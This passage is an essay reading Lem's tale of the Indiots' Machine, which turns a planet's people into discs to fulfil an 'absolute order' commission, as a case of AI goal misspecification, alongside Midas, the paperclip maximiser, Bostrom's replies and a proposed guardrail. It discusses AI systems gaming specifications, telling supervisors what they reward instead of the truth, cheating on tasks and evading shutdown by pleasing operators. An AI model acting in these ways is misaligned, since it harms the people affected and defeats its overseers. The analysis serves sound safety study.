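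Klapaucius has two objections to the plan, both of which remind Gräfrath of Schopenhauer. One is that Trurl would first have to prove that not existing is worse than existing, since otherwise he does his creatures no favour by making them. The other is that their happiness, however great, can't make up for past torments or for the misery that still fills the cosmos. In the terms used above, V is total happiness, which Trurl can raise as high as he likes without helping anyone who was unhappy before he began.

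Happiness is still a better target than order. Order is a property of an arrangement, so a field of discs can have it with nobody there. Happiness needs somebody to feel it, so a machine that maximised it would have to keep at least one mind going. But that mind needn't be an Indiot's. A planet covered with Trurl's contemplators would meet the target even if all the people who had asked for happiness were gone.

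Klapaucius thinks machines should stick to smaller jobs, such as easing the cares of life and seeing that justice is done. Buying food for the starving workers would have been one such job. It scores only 50 for order in the table, so a machine told to make order absolute would not choose it.

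## What the story has been used to show about AI, and how far it holds

There are very few documented uses of the Indiots to explain AI goals. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, up to 1993. The timeline lists a play and several novels, but nothing by Lem. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, has an article on stories that illustrate what can go wrong with an AI's goals, and the article doesn't mention him either.

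Lem would not have come first in any case, because the timeline credits perverse instantiation to "With Folded Hands" (1947), a novelette by the American writer Jack Williamson. Its machines have orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In Lem's story, from six years later, the Indiots rule out that sort of coercion before their constructor starts work.

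Lem's story anticipates an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 imagined a society of machines that carries on after human extinction. Good's society is complex and interesting but apparently pointless, because nobody is there to take an interest. The Indiots' Machine has a detailed plan for a period when nobody is left.

### Lem's other machines

Writers who connect Lem with AI use his other works. Alexey Turchin, posting as avturchin (2016), cites a "1959 prediction" by Lem in the full title of *AI safety in the age of neural networks*. The prediction comes from the detective novel *The Investigation* and has nothing to do with the Indiots. A character in the novel explains that once weapons reach their limit, an arms race must move on to the brains that command them. Each side builds a strategic computer, and the computer's first demand is to be made bigger. If a parliament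 stops to debate the request, the enemy may take the lead, so parliament eventually loses its say.

Turchin uses the passage from *The Investigation* to argue that AI may advance fairly slowly, through competition between two great systems. lukeprog's timeline dates the idea that an arms race could hasten a machine takeover to 1966, but Lem described it seven years earlier. The parliament in the novel has to surrender power to a machine to keep up in the arms race, whereas the Indiots' assembly did so because it was frightened and tired.

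*Ijon Tichy meets artificial Intelligence* features the same traveller as the Indiots story, but it draws on his Twenty-first Voyage. Most of the other discussion centres on *The Cyberiad*, the main collection of tales about Trurl and Klapaucius. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, read five of these tales as warnings. In "How the World Was Saved", Trurl builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter n. When ordered to do nothing, it starts to create nothingness by emptying the universe. It stops before destroying everything, but it can restore only the lost things that begin with n.

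Of the five tales, the one about the letter n is the closest to the Indiots, since its machine carries out an order as worded. Krzanowski and Polak nevertheless attach the best-known AI example, the paperclip factory, to "Trurl's Machine", in which a huge thinking machine insists that two and two make seven and chases its builder for contradicting it. The paperclip example would fit the letter n tale better, because the machine in "Trurl's Machine" isn't fulfilling anyone's stated goal.

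Zebrowski (2021), in *Artificial instinct*, complains that writers on AI ethics keep citing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules his fictional robots must follow, and almost never cite Lem. The 2012 anthology *Robot Ethics* mentions the laws 13 times across nine chapters. Zebrowski prefers Lem because his stories focus on human and social failures instead of technical breakdowns. The Indiots would have been an excellent example, but Zebrowski too argues mainly from *The Cyberiad* and *Mortal Engines*, another collection of robot tales.

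### Midas, the broom and the paperclips

Stuart Russell, quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), cites the usual examples of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas to show that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold, then touches his food and his daughter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the myth to explain why it is hard to give an AI a goal whose literal wording matches what was intended. In Goethe's ballad, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and forgets the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water.

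The modern addition is the paperclip maximiser. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, describes an advanced AI that is given the task of making paperclips and turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or machines for making them. It doesn't aim to wipe anyone out. Bostrom files this example under a separate failure he calls infrastructure profusion, in which the machine takes over resources to serve its project. *Superintelligence 12* explains that a target of only ten paperclips wouldn't necessarily help, because the machine could always spend more resources making sure there really were ten.

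People die in the paperclip example because they are made of useful material. If the machine had enough iron elsewhere and a reason to stop, it could leave them alone. The Indiots' Machine could not spare the Indiots even on a bigger planet, because it treats the Indiots themselves as the disorder.

Midas and the apprentice also ask only for themselves, whereas an assembly of clergy and owners commissions the Indiots' Machine on behalf of a whole planet, and the workers are the first to suffer. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) criticises Russell's work on AI for assuming that human interests are "universal, neutral, and conflict-free". The Midas story can't illustrate that criticism, because his is the only wish that counts. The Indiots' story can, because readers have to ask whose goal the Machine has before asking how well it fulfils it.

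Midas attached no conditions to his wish, so readers may conclude that he should have worded it more carefully. The Indiots, however, debated for a year and put limits on the Machine's conduct ahead of its goal. Asimov's robots also have built-in safeguards, but these tend to fail by clashing with a situation that nobody foresaw. In "Liar!", an example that AISafety.info gives, a robot that must not harm humans will hurt somebody whether it tells the truth or keeps quiet. The Indiots' safeguard fails even though the Machine claims to have respected it throughout and the assembly agrees, so an inspector checking for broken rules would have found none.

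The victims' cooperation is Lem's strangest addition to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Millions of Indiots queue for the Rainbow Palace, and the rest send their neighbours. Krzanowski and Polak conclude from *The Cyberiad* that people need "a red button and someone to control it". The Indiots had something close to that when the Machine stopped its engines to hear their complaint, but they went away satisfied. I. J. Good warned in 1970 that an extremely intelligent machine might avoid being switched off by recommending its own operators and seeing that they were well paid, but the Indiots cooperated with their Machine without being bribed.

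### Would a capable machine know better?

One objection to the story is that a machine clever enough to turn people into discs should also be clever enough to see that they don't want it. A reader in the *Superintelligence 12* group makes a similar argument about a machine ordered to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The reader thinks this order leaves no room for a perverse result, because a machine that can't understand "without killing" can't be trusted to understand "make ten paperclips" either. But the reader concedes that nobody specifies an AI's original goals in English.

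According to *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom replies that the machine does know what its makers meant, but its goal is to make them smile, not to do what they meant when they gave it that goal. The same summary quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of AI disaster scenarios, as saying that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He means that an intelligent machine needn't want power, but by the same reasoning it needn't want to respect other people's intentions either. Lem's Machine didn't need to want power, since the assembly gave it absolute power.

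The Machine's speech fits Bostrom's reply. The Machine knows the Indiots' laws well enough to defend itself under them. It never says it misunderstood the commission, and it blames the complaint on the Indiots' muddled thinking.

A better reason to doubt that the Machine resembles the AI of 2026 is how it got its goal. The constructor built it to a commission, whereas developers train today's systems without writing the resulting goals into them. According to Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Lem himself was convinced by the 1960s that machine intelligence would evolve instead of being designed, and that it might be profoundly alien to us.

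The problem of misspecified goals remains when a system is trained, but it splits in two. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes the "outer" problem of providing rewards that match what people want from the "inner" problem of getting the system to learn the intended goal. If human supervisors often give rewards on the basis of false beliefs, the system may learn to be as convincing as possible instead of truthful, even if it understands that its developers wanted the truth. So the objection holds only if a capable system would both understand the intended goal and adopt it.

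Language models have largely taken the first step, and any leading model can explain why the Indiots would not want to be discs. AISafety.info notes that some people think this makes the genie's kind of failure less likely, and that the field is still debating it. But a model can explain a goal without adopting it, so good answers don't show whether it has taken the second step.

The example of the mistaken supervisor suggests a test. Researchers could ask a model questions on which its supervisor holds a false belief, after telling it what the supervisor believes and that the developers want the truth. If the model knew the right answer but still gave the one the supervisor would reward, ignorance couldn't explain the choice.

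Such a result would support the core of Bostrom's reply, but only for that model and the rewards used to train it. It wouldn't show what the model would do with real power, so it couldn't show that catastrophe is likely. A truthful answer would be reassuring about questions of this kind, but less so about situations the test left out.

Counting how often an AI agent cheats on its tasks would be a broader test. Even an agent that cheated in only 1% of runs would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs, if the runs were independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

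The rate at which an AI cheats on tasks does not measure the odds of an Indiot-style disaster, because cheating is closer to specification gaming than to what the Machine did. An agent can carry out a terrible commission without cheating. The Machine delivered the order it had promised, so it might well have scored perfectly on a test for cheating.

### What an invented case can prove

The other objection is that Lem made everything up. He decided that the Machine would choose discs, that the Indiots would queue, and that the assembly would find no law broken. AISafety.info advises readers to treat such stories as illustrations, not arguments, and adds that some dangerous scenarios may get little attention because they would make dull entertainment. Grba accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but denies that it gives valid foresight, because it is drama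 written for popular consumption.

Krzanowski and Polak take Lem's machine that insists two plus two is seven as a warning that superintelligent systems will have a logic we can't understand. Zebrowski sees the same machine's anger at being corrected as extremely human, and calls Lem's robot fiction "one giant mockery" of the idea of superintelligence. Since careful readers can draw opposite lessons from the tale, it can't settle what a superintelligent system would be like. The story of the Indiots isn't a forecast either, so the Machine's victory is no reason to raise an estimate of the risk from AI.

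The story can reveal a gap in a specification without predicting what real machines will do. One coherent counterexample refutes the claim that any policy is acceptable if it produces order and forces nobody, even if the counterexample never happens. The first fifteen days of the Rainbow Palace provide one, which shows that the wording permits a disaster. Estimating how likely a machine is to find that disaster, or to be able to carry it out, requires evidence about real machines.

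*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) collects decisions that AIs and robots make in science fiction and uses them to improve the behaviour of real robots. One entry comes from an episode of *Doctor Who* in which an AI running a sleep service ignores a warning from another AI. The suggested explanation is that the first AI may have treated efficiency as an "absolute" priority. The Indiots used the same word in their commission, with disastrous results. Although the episode is invented, a robot's developers can still ask what their robot would do in the same position.

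A story can also test a proposed remedy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a guardrail for AI agents that allows for ambiguous rules. It would block an action if the probability of violating any plausible interpretation of the safety rules exceeded some threshold. In symbols, with I the set of plausible interpretations and t the threshold, the guardrail blocks action a whenever

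max P(a violates i) > t, over all i in I.

The Indiots' rule was that nobody may be forced. On one interpretation, this means only that nobody may push people through the palace door, and the Machine complies. On another, people must also know what they are agreeing to, and the Machine almost certainly violates this because it never told the crowds what was inside. A single violation is enough to trigger the guardrail, so it would keep the palace shut at any reasonable threshold.

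This works only if I includes the second interpretation. On Earth, most people would include it without much thought. Under Indiot law, however, even starving workers counted as free. A guardrail that used that law's definition of force might have left out the second interpretation, and would then have let the palace open.
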